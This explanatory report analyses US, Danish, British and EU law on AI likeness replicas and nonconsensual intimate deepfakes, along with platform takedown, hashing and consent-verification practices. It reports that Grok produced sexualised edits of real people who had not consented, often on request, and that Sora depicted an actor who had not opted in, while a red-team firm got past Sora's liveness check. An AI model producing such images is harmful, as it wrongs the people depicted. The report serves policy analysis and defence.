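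For the colleague, $5,000 is much better than the $750 minimum in California's publicity statute, which he could claim only if the use were commercial. He would have three years from discovering the video to sue, and if he won, the poster would also pay his legal fees. If he lost, he would owe the poster's fees only if he had sued in bad faith. He would still have to show that the clip was not satire or another permitted use.

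The bill would also settle the disagreement between federal appeals courts over Section 230 for this new right. Its text classifies it as a law "pertaining to intellectual property", so Section 230 would not shield social networks from claims under it, whichever court heard the case. The bill would override state claims about replicas in expressive works, except for those that existed on 2 January 2025 and those under state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. California's AB 2602 and AB 1836 took effect on 1 January 2025, so they meet the cut-off by one day.

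### The argument over takedowns

Supporters' arguments are mostly about fraud and consent. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, warned against giving "scammers and online predators a free pass" to exploit voices and faces (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). The RIAA, the recording industry's trade body, welcomed protection "for all Americans" (*Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors*, 2026). It also has a more direct interest, because the bill would let a record company sue over replicas of artists it has under exclusive contract.

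The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, opposed the 2025 version. It argued that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability, that automated filters cannot judge context, and that complainants could unmask anonymous critics too easily. The 2026 revision added the counter-notice and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn.

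The counter-notice only partly answers EFF's objection. Suppose a journalist uploads an exact copy of a fake clip with a caption explaining that it is fake. The news exception should protect her from a lawsuit, but her copy has the same fingerprint as the original, so a cautious platform would remove both. She would then have to visit a notary, and the platform could still decline to restore the clip.

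The platform also has a financial incentive to remove clips. If it keeps a clip because it reasonably believes that the clip is not a replica, and a court finds that it is one, the platform owes only actual losses. This limit doesn't apply if the platform recognises a replica but wrongly believes that an exception covers it. A platform deciding whether a realistic clip is fair commentary therefore risks $25,000 if it leaves the clip up and nothing under the bill if it takes the clip down. The penalty for dishonest notices should deter some abuse, but it doesn't help when a complainant is honestly mistaken.

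EFF's concern about anonymity seems well founded, because a clerk checks only the paperwork. But without a way to identify the poster, the colleague could get the video removed and never find anyone to sue.

### Progress in Congress

The 2026 NO FAKES Act is the fourth version of the proposal in roughly three years, counting a 2023 discussion draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026, as Donaldson (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight reported.

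On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but lets any one senator block it. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, objected, partly because it might affect satire, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". An attempt to combine the bill with measures on children's online safety and state AI laws had also failed.

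Another attempt to pass the bill failed on 17 November. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law.

### California's protections for performers

Under AB 2602, a contract clause that lets someone use a performer's digital replica is unenforceable if three things are true: the replica would replace work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the clause does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. A voice actor who signs a vague clause without a lawyer or union can therefore have it declared unenforceable, but the same clause may bind her if her lawyer negotiated it. The NO FAKES Act would be stricter, since a vague licence would be invalid even if the performer had a lawyer.

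AB 1836 protects dead performers and other people whose likenesses had commercial value when they died. It requires their heirs' consent for a replica in a film, television programme or sound recording, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. California's older law on dead people's likenesses dealt mainly with merchandise and advertising, so studios had more freedom to recreate a dead performer in a new film. Neither statute gives a living private person a general right to have a replica taken down.

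### Denmark's proposal

Denmark's government wants to add protection against imitations of people to the country's copyright act, although a person's face is not a created work. The proposal would require consent before anyone makes a realistic imitation of a person available to the public, and protection would last for 50 years after the person's death, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). An earlier draft covered foreign nationals as well as Danes.

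One practical advantage of using copyright is that the person depicted can report an imitation through procedures that platforms already have. The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for how platforms handle illegal content, but national law can determine what is illegal, so these procedures apply once Danish law forbids the imitation. Olson (2026), in *Denmark’s unique deepfake law*, expects the approach to matter beyond Denmark and perhaps to serve as a model. That is plausible for other EU countries because they share these platform rules, but a Danish ban would not by itself make a clip illegal in all of them.

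The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and social criticism (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026). The exemption does not apply if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. A platform receiving a complaint about a political clip would therefore have to judge both whether the clip is satire and how dangerous it is.

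The Danish government planned for the law to start on 1 July 2026 but missed that date. In October the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, put forward a new bill that she hoped would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a picture of Stampe herself into a video without her consent. People in Denmark cannot yet rely on the new protection.

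### The British campaign

On 30 November 2026 the performers' union Equity published an open letter asking the British culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, to create "personality rights". Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench signed it. Equity counted more than 5,000 of its members among the signatories, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (2026) puts the total above 6,000.

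The campaign wants rights for politicians and the public as well as performers, covering appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. That goes further than the American bill. A video of a generated stranger who walks and gestures exactly like a famous comedian might infringe the proposed British right, even if the stranger had a different face and voice. Such a rule would be hard to apply, because people pick up mannerisms from one another and comedians imitate other people's mannerisms as part of their work.

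The letter overstates the gap when it says "there are no protections in place". Britain has criminal laws on sexual deepfakes, and the singer Rihanna won a case against the clothing chain Topshop over a T-shirt bearing her photograph, because buyers were likely to think she had approved it. But her claim depended on customers being misled, so a similar claim would not help an actor whose replica appears in a free clip that nobody takes for an endorsement.

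### Duties of generators and hosts

These measures require much more of services that host videos than of those that generate them. Under the NO FAKES Act, the developer of a general video generator would not have to check uploaded faces, refuse names or ask for proof of consent, but it could not design or promote the product as a way to replicate particular people without permission. A host would have to accept notices, remove the reported clips and block identical copies.

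Denmark's proposal likewise concerns sharing. A generator that delivers a clip privately to one user would probably not be making it available to the public, but a platform that received a valid complaint would have to act. AB 2602 governs contracts between performers and whoever hires them, and places no duty on generators or platforms. AB 1836 could apply more broadly because it covers anyone who "produces" or distributes a replica of a dead performer. It is unclear whether the producer is the user who typed the request, the company whose model made the video, or both.

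The distinction between generating and hosting images is harder to draw when one company does both, as when Grok posts an altered picture on X in reply to a user. Under the NO FAKES Act, a site that mainly hosts users' uploads becomes liable only after it receives a notice. As worded, this applies even if the site's own generator made the picture, so X could wait for a complaint about an image that its own software had created and published.

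## Nonconsensual intimate video

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a US federal law that President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, sets a deadline for removing nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images or video of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. NCII includes real recordings, such as one leaked by a former partner, as well as generated ones. The Act calls a fabricated depiction a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one.

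### Why the harm needs no fame, profit or deception

Suppose a man takes a dental hygienist's photograph from her clinic's website, generates a video of her naked and posts it in a large group chat. Publicity law offers her little help because she isn't famous and he earns nothing from the video. Defamation law also offers little, because he tells everyone that the video is fake and so nobody believes anything false about her. But she still has to treat patients who may have watched it.

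The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a Senate bill that would let victims sue, states in its findings that labelling a forgery as fake does not reduce the harm. Even when viewers know the images are fake, victims lose control over their likeness, may fear in public that people they meet have seen the images, and sometimes withdraw from online life.

Fame mostly affects the number of forgeries. Paris Hilton says more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). An ex-boyfriend also leaked a real video of her when she was 19.

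The hygienist's video is wrong because she did not consent to it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act defines consent as affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorisation, free from force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. Agreeing to have an intimate picture made, or sending it to one person, does not amount to agreeing to its publication. If the hygienist had let a boyfriend generate such a video as a private joke, he would still need her permission to post it.

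### What a prosecutor has to prove

To convict the man, a prosecutor would first have to show that he knowingly published the video through an online service. The Act doesn't define "publish", so a court might have to decide whether sharing the video in a group chat counts.

The video must also be a digital forgery of an identifiable person. A face, a birthmark or another recognisable feature is enough to identify someone. "Intimate" has the meaning Congress gave it in a 2022 law, which includes sexually explicit conduct and exposed genitals or female nipples. A fake video of someone in a bikini would usually fall outside that definition.

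The prosecutor then has to show that the woman depicted did not consent, that the depiction is not a matter of public concern, and that the defendant intended or caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

Another element is hard to apply to forgeries. The video must not depict something the person "voluntarily exposed" in a public or commercial setting. That makes sense for a real recording of someone sunbathing naked on a public beach. But if a forgery depicts an adult film performer, the defendant could argue that she has already exposed her body commercially. The better answer is that she never performed the forged scene and so never exposed what it depicts, though the text doesn't settle the point.

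When the person depicted is under 18, the prosecutor does not have to prove harm or a lack of consent, but must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Material that meets the federal definition of child pornography falls under older laws instead.

The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery, for instance to extort money, carries up to 18 months for an adult victim and 30 months for a minor. Threats to publish real images carry the same maximum as publishing them. Courts must also order restitution to the victim and make the offender forfeit any proceeds. The Act exempts several good-faith disclosures, so the hygienist's friend could send the video to the police without committing an offence.

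### A label, a drawing and a clip nobody shared

The Act's test is whether a reasonable person, viewing the depiction "as a whole", could tell it from an authentic one. If the man had put the words "AI-generated" across the bottom of the video, he could have argued that the label was part of the whole and showed that the video was fake. A prosecutor could have replied that the test concerns how the body and face look, since otherwise anyone could evade the law by adding a label. The man's argument would be weaker if the label appeared only in a caption outside the picture. The DEFIANCE Act would remove this doubt from civil claims, because it covers a realistic forgery regardless of what a label or the surrounding context implies.

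A stylised drawing of a real person naked is not a digital forgery, including under the DEFIANCE Act, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Federal obscenity law can also cover drawings when they depict children.

The Take It Down Act criminalises publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) and threatening to publish it. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the Act as criminalising the creation of NCII, but the text contains no such offence. Someone who makes a realistic video and keeps it on his computer, without threatening to publish it, has not committed a crime under the Act. A generator that delivers a forgery to one user has therefore not necessarily helped anyone commit that crime, though it has made the crime very easy to commit later.

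### Removal within 48 hours

The Act's second part applies to covered platforms, which are mainly websites and apps that serve the public and primarily host material from their users. It also covers sites that regularly publish NCII as part of their business, but not email or broadband providers.

Each platform must give people a way to request removal. The hygienist would send a signed request that locates the video, states her good-faith belief that it is not consensual and gives her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the video and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies.

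The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced these duties since 19 May 2026. A platform can face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). If each ignored request counted as one violation, ignoring 100 requests could cost a platform about $5.3 million.

The removal duty may apply to more material than the crimes do, as noted on Eric Goldman's blog. A request must concern an intimate depiction published without consent, but it doesn't have to show that publication caused harm or that the depiction is not a matter of public concern. This part of the Act also doesn't repeat the requirement that a fake be indistinguishable from an authentic picture, so a victim could try to use it against a cruder fake.

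False requests are a risk under these rules. A rival of an adult performer could pretend to act for her and ask a platform to remove a scene that she filmed and posted herself. The Act has no counter-notice procedure and no penalty for false requests, whereas the proposed NO FAKES Act has both. Under either, a cautious platform will tend to remove the scene. Under the Act, this is because it risks a penalty if it leaves genuine NCII online, but is protected if it removes material in good faith based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent.

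There is good reason to favour fast removal, because a wrongly removed scene can be restored, but removing the hygienist's video late would not undo the views or delete the copies people had downloaded. A counter-notice that restored the video unless she sued would put the burden on her. A penalty for knowingly false removal requests would be easier to defend, because it would not delay removal.

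### Enforcement in the United States

Federal prosecutors had won three cases involving nudified or otherwise manipulated images by July 2026, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which draws on a report by the publication Court Watch. Each defendant had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would work as well against more isolated abuse, such as by an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes pictures of one person. The hygienist's case is of that kind, and prosecutors have less reason to spend months on it than on a man with dozens of victims.

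Authorities have also seized websites. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports a federal seizure in June. In September, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced that his office had seized 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026).

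The FTC has warned 12 "nudify" websites, which alter photographs of clothed people to make them appear naked (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). In its template letter, the FTC cites the lack of a way to request removal of images that appear on the site, and notes that it has not formally determined that the recipient broke the law. But a removal process does little when a site sends the image straight to the customer, because the victim may not know the image exists and the copy that can hurt her is on someone else's phone.

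### The DEFIANCE Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not expressly let victims sue. A 2022 federal law lets them sue over real intimate images, but whether it covers forgeries is unsettled, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General. Courts might infer that it doesn't, because Congress created a separate offence for forgeries in 2025 without mentioning them in the older law.

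The DEFIANCE Act would settle the question by adding forgeries to the 2022 law. The hygienist could sue anyone who knowingly shared the video, made or possessed it intending to share it, or asked for it and received it. She could sue only if the defendant knew that she did not consent or recklessly disregarded that possibility.

She could also sue over a clip that the man made only for himself. She would have to show that he knew or recklessly disregarded both that she had not consented and that making the clip harmed her or was likely to. She would first have to find out about the clip, which would probably happen only if someone saw his screen or searched his computer.

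The victim could recover $150,000 in damages, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead seek her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. The court could add punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the video. It could also let her sue under a pseudonym, since an ordinary lawsuit would link her name to the video in public records. She would have ten years to sue, starting when she discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later.

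The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026. The House had not voted on it as of 2 December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. Like the NO FAKES Act, it will lapse if the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends. Semblen found only eight members of Congress on record as supporting the current version, and none as opposing it.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected in 2024 that an earlier version of the bill could bring a flood of lawsuits against platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, argues that the bill targets the people who make and spread the images. The text mostly supports the foundation's view, because liability requires knowledge and the bill does not remove Section 230's protection for hosts. The meaning of "knowingly produced" is less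 clear for a company whose generator made the forgery automatically at a user's request.

### Laws on making, requesting and supplying

In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share a fake intimate photo or video of someone without their consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating or requesting one, which came into force in early 2026. Someone who asks forum users to undress a person in a photograph can commit the requesting offence even if nobody makes the image. The offences cover only images that appear to be photographs or film, so they exclude cartoons. In December 2025 the government announced plans to outlaw creating and supplying nudification tools.

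The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that produce nonconsensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems sold for this purpose and those sold without reasonable safety measures against it. A general video generator can therefore break the rule without advertising nudity. This duty is much broader than the one American federal law places on generators.

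Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, says the ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person. The American laws cover only visual depictions, so they would not apply to a sexual recording in a cloned voice. Under the EU ban, consent must be explicit, informed and specific. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, so a company that turns over €1 billion could owe €70 million.

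| Law or bill | Realistic fake with a label | Stylised drawing of an adult | Realistic clip made but never shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | Disputed | No | No, unless someone threatens to publish it |
| DEFIANCE Act (bill) | Yes | No | Yes, if the maker knew of or disregarded the likely harm |
| England and Wales | Probably | No | Yes |
| EU ban | Probably | No | Can put the system's provider in breach, but is not aimed at private users |

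Which safety measures count as reasonable is still undecided. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

While the EU was negotiating the ban, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when other people misuse or break into their systems. It was particularly worried about open-source developers. The reference to reasonable measures partly addresses this concern, although open-source developers can take such measures only before they release the weights.

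The ban has had little visible effect so far on the services it most obviously targets. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU just after it began to apply, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This evidence is too early to show that the ban has failed, but many such sites can move to another address or country, and their owners don't want to add safeguards because the forbidden pictures are their product.

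### Grok and the edit button

The political pressure for the EU ban came largely from the use of a mainstream product, xAI's chatbot Grok. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit pictures in other people's posts with Grok. Users asked it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothing. The women did not have to agree, and often found out when the altered pictures appeared under their own posts.

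The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These figures don't measure NCII as the law defines it, because they include pictures of people in swimwear and underwear. The group also didn't examine the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many images were edits of real people's photographs. Even if only 1% of the sexualised images were such edits, that would be about 30,000 in eleven days.

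On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. The change drew immediate criticism. Paying users are easier to trace, but their requests can still be unacceptable. The following week, X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

Reuters reporters gave Grok ordinary clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often stating that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 per cent) later that month. Competing chatbots refused the same or similar requests. The reporters made too few requests to estimate an error rate for ordinary use, but the comparison suggests that the failure came from how xAI had set up its product rather than from a limit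 of the technology.

Regulators responded quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and in January Britain's media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. In August, JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) called the image-editing update a loophole and cited it as a reason to monitor safety controls continuously. Tests run only before the update would have missed the problem.

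The episode also led to legislation. EU negotiators agreed on their ban in May after the outrage over Grok, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both nudify apps and Grok's conduct but thinks the law is far too broad. Bans on tools tend to be too broad because software that can undress a stranger in a photograph can also retouch a painter's study of a paid model.

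### Finding copies with hashes

Once someone has reported a video, a platform can look for copies by hash matching. A hash is a digital fingerprint, like those the NO FAKES Act would have sites use. A cryptographic hash changes completely if even one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies and misses a copy saved at lower quality.

A perceptual hash tolerates small changes because it describes roughly how a picture looks. In one simple version, software shrinks a frame to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one, giving 64 digits. It compares two frames by counting the positions where their digits differ.

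Suppose the platform treats two frames as a match if their hashes differ in at most 10 positions. The hash of a frame from a compressed copy of the hygienist's video might differ from the original in 3 positions, so it would match. The hashes of two unrelated frames would differ in about 32 positions on average if each digit were equally likely to be 0 or 1. Raising the limit catches more heavily edited copies but also produces more false matches. To compare videos, software can hash frames at regular intervals and look for a series of matches.

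Platforms can share hashes without sharing the pictures. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets people compute a hash on their own device and sends only the hash to participating companies. If the hygienist has the file, she could use StopNCII to block a copy that nobody has posted yet.

Perceptual hashing can do more than American law demands, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a search only for known identical copies. But it will usually miss a new forgery. If the man runs the generator again with the same photograph and prompt, it starts from different random noise and produces a different pose, room and lighting. The pattern of light and dark squares changes, so the hash probably will too. The hygienist's face may be just as recognisable, but the hash describes the arrangement of the picture and does not identify the face.

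### Refusing without knowing who it is

A video generator can refuse a request before there is any video to report. For most uses of a likeness, it would need to identify the person depicted and establish whether they agreed. For sexual content, it can apply a simpler rule and refuse any request that involves a real person unless it has verified that person's consent.

Under this rule, the generator needs to detect only that the upload shows a person and that the requested video would be sexual. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort material into categories, can detect both from the files, the prompt and the finished frames. The generator doesn't need the hygienist's name or a database of faces, so the rule protects the hygienist as well as it protects Paris Hilton.

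Refusing every request to turn photographs of real people into sexual video blocks some consensual requests. A performer may want to generate a scene of herself, or a couple may both have agreed. Such requests are probably a small share of the total on a general-purpose service. If, for example, 300 of 10,000 requests had the consent of everyone depicted, refusing them all would also block 9,700 nonconsensual ones. A wrongly refused performer is inconvenienced but can use a service that checks consent, while a nonconsensual video can harm the person depicted for years.

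The rule works best when there is an upload. If a generator allows sexual videos of invented adults, a user can try to get a real person's face through a name or description, and the generator may have to recognise the face after all. As the T-shirt prompt showed, an image model can also reproduce a real person when the user didn't ask for one. Refusing all realistic sexual content would prevent most of these cases, but it would also block a lot of lawful fiction.

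Uploads cause a similar difficulty if users can claim that a photograph is generated and shows no real person. The safest policy is to treat every realistic face as real. This restricts people who work with synthetic characters, but it avoids relying on a classifier to make a distinction that viewers often cannot make.

"Sexual" also has no sharp boundary. A rule against nudity would have allowed most of the bikini edits that Grok made, while a rule against revealing clothing would block a swimming club's promotional video and a shop's swimwear catalogue. For edits, a generator can check the change as well as the result, and refuse to remove or shrink the clothes of anyone in an uploaded photograph. It would still accept the swimming club's pictures, because the swimmers were already wearing swimsuits. It would refuse to show a user what a friend would look like in a swimsuit, but that seems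 a small loss.

Information outside the generated file can also identify a person. Someone could take a lawful video of an invented woman and post it with the hygienist's name and workplace. The generator has no access to a caption that the user adds later. If nothing in the video resembles the hygienist, it is doubtful that the American laws cover the post, though her colleagues might still believe the video shows her.

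The rule does not protect anyone from a service that chooses not to adopt it, or from someone running an open-weight model on their own computer. Such a model may have been fine-tuned on a particular person.

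## Consent and how it is verified

A generator that refuses sexual videos of real people unless they have agreed needs a way to check whether they have. The strongest evidence is verified consent, meaning permission that the person depicted gives after their identity has been confirmed. But people use "consent" to mean several different things, and verifying one may provide no evidence of the others.

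### Five things called consent

Suppose a gym films its yoga teacher, with her consent, so that members can follow her class at home. If the gym wants to use the recording to generate videos of classes she never taught, it also needs her consent to a replica. Lehrman and Sage, the voice actors who sued Lovo, say they agreed to record scripts but never agreed to be cloned.

A teacher who accepts a replica of herself may want to consent only to particular uses. For example, she might allow it to teach new classes but not to advertise diet pills. She might also let other people use it, such as members who want her in birthday greetings, but this is riskier because she no longer chooses the videos.

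Finally, a member might upload the teacher's photograph to another generator and tick a box saying that she agreed. This is an attestation, a user's statement about someone else's consent. It gives the company grounds to ban a user who lied, but the teacher may never learn that anyone claimed she had consented.

### How Sora's likeness feature worked

OpenAI's Sora app, for making and sharing short videos, relied heavily on consent. In December 2024, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use people's likenesses in an earlier version of Sora. On 30 September 2025, it launched a new model, Sora 2, with an invitation-only app in the United States and Canada, and made the use of likenesses much more widely available.

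At launch, the Sora app blocked videos of real people except users who had opted in through a feature called "cameo", according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). It also restricted all video uploads and any photographs that showed realistic people. OpenAI, which lost a trademark ruling over the word "cameo", later renamed the feature "characters".

Users enrolled by making a short recording of their face and voice in the app. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here*, this recording both verified their identity and captured their likeness. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that users had to follow a series of instructions to authenticate themselves. This kind of check is called a liveness check because it tests whether a live person is in front of the camera rather than a picture or an old recording.

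According to OpenAI's *Characters*, users then chose who could put them in videos: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could revoke that permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. Nobody could download those drafts, and published videos carried a watermark.

Axios reported that cameo owners could approve a use as well as delete it, but OpenAI describes only reviewing and deleting, which leave owners to check the videos themselves. If strangers made 500 ten-second clips a day with someone's cameo, the owner would need about 83 minutes each day to watch them all.

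Jake Paul, a boxer and social media personality, let other people use his cameo but did not agree to each scene they made with it. They made videos of him giving makeup tutorials, shoplifting from Taco Bell and holding up a 7-Eleven, according to Scientific American, and on 8 October he posted a video threatening to sue. *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* describes other people who shared their likenesses and then saw themselves shouting racial slurs or appearing in material for fetish accounts.

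At first, owners who gave permission had almost no control over how others used their likeness, 9to5Mac noted. In October, OpenAI let owners write instructions for their cameo, such as never to appear in violent or political content. OpenAI also introduced a "strict mode", which placed tighter limits on embarrassing scenes and major changes to the owner's appearance when people the owner didn't follow used the likeness. These settings brought broad permission closer to consent for particular uses, though software still had to judge which scenes were embarrassing.

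### Bryan Cranston's complaint

Early users generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice although he had not opted in. He complained to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025 the union, Cranston, OpenAI, two talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations". It said its policy had required opt-in from the start, it had strengthened its safeguards, and it would respond quickly to complaints. The policy covered living people, though the families of Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead figures had also complained, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*.

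Users could make these videos without defeating the cameo check. Sora restricted uploads showing people, so the model had most likely learned Cranston's likeness in training, and the filters that should have blocked it missed some requests. A consent check covers only people who enrol. Protecting everyone else is much harder, because the generator has to recognise that a video shows a real person. The joint statement includes no failure rate from before or after the fix. The *System Card* reports how well OpenAI blocked sexual content that used a likeness, but has no figure for other unauthorised depictions.

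SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, called opt-in "the only way to do business". Under the alternative, opt-out, a company uses a person's likeness until that person objects. Sora initially treated copyrighted characters similarly, leaving rights holders to ask for removal. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material (Michigan Public, 2025). A private person without an agent or a union has even less chance of finding every video of herself.

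Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours for every person it tried to impersonate, according to Ostrovsky (2025) in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*. OpenAI replied that the test had used sophisticated methods and that it was continually strengthening Sora. Reality Defender benefits commercially from finding such weaknesses. Ostrovsky also does not say how many people the company tried to impersonate, so the test shows that the check could fail but not how often impostors got through in practice.

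### Taking the user's word

OpenAI later relaxed its rule on photographs. By 23 March 2026, users could make videos from pictures of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had consented (OpenAI, *Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). OpenAI applied stricter content limits to these videos than to characters, and even stricter ones if anyone in the picture looked young. Stricter limits make sense when the evidence of consent is weaker. But a friend without a Sora account could not review or delete the drafts.

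The interface for developers building Sora 2 into their own products was much stricter. According to OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*, it did not allow real people at all and blocked human characters unless a customer arranged special access. It also rejected input pictures containing human faces, so by default developers could not animate photographs of themselves.

On 24 March, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The app closed on 26 April and the developers' interface on 24 September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and concentrate its staff and computing power. Downloads had fallen by 45 per cent by January. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the disputes over deepfakes as background, but neither report gives them as the reason for the closure.

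### What withdrawal can undo

Withdrawing consent works best before anyone publishes the video. If a Sora user deleted a friend's draft video that depicted them, usually no copy was left, because the friend could not have downloaded the draft. Once the friend had published the video, the user could still remove it from Sora, but not from other sites or from the phones of people who had saved it.

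When someone deletes a Google avatar, Google removes the recordings of their face and voice from its systems and stops making new videos with that avatar. It does not delete videos they have already published. This matters less than it would have on Sora, because only the account holder can use a Google avatar, so they made those videos themselves and can usually take them down.

Sora's closure also removed the controls. OpenAI will permanently delete users' data after any final opportunity to export it, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Clips already saved elsewhere will remain, but the people in them can no longer use Sora's list of videos to learn which clips to look for.

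### Which generators check now

To create a Google avatar, users look into the camera, move their head and read specific numbers aloud, according to Android Authority (2026). The numbers make it harder to reuse an old recording. Google tells users to keep other faces and voices out of the background. It does not offer avatars in Gemini in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Only the owner can use an avatar, which avoids Jake Paul's problem. But avatars are optional, and Google notes that users can still upload photographs, so the avatar check does not protect the people in them.

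The checks for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 depend on which service a customer uses. ComfyUI, a tool for building image and video workflows, sends users to ByteDance for a liveness check that takes less than a minute, according to ComfyUI's *Seedance 2.0 Real Human*. The user then gets an ID for the verified person. When the user submits another picture with that ID, ByteDance compares the face with the original and skips the liveness check if they match. This is convenient for a film-maker who works with one actor, but it also lets the film-maker generate the next scene without asking the actor again. APIYI, a reseller, describes a similar liveness check for Seedance 2.5.

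Venice, which offers the same Seedance 2.0 model, detects faces in uploads and asks only for an attestation, according to its *Seedance Face-Media Consent*. The video service Higgsfield has users confirm that they have permission for all visible faces. Higgsfield calls this step "strong", but the step relies entirely on the user's word, unlike HeyGen's verification for custom avatars.

### The case for refusing by default

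At launch, Sora refused to depict anyone who had not enrolled. One argument for this rule applies to any video generator. A realistic video can wrong the person it depicts, the developer can't know what the user will do with it, and consent is easy to check. A generator should therefore refuse to depict real people unless it has verified their consent.

The cases of the hygienist and the sobbing colleague are good evidence that a video can wrong someone, though some videos, such as satire, may be legitimate without consent. Whether to refuse all unverified requests also depends on how much good the refused videos would have done. Let p be the share of unverified requests that would wrong someone, H the average harm from one of those videos, and B the average benefit of a harmless one. Refusing them all does more good than harm if pH > (1 − p)B. If H is 50 times B, this holds when p is above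 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

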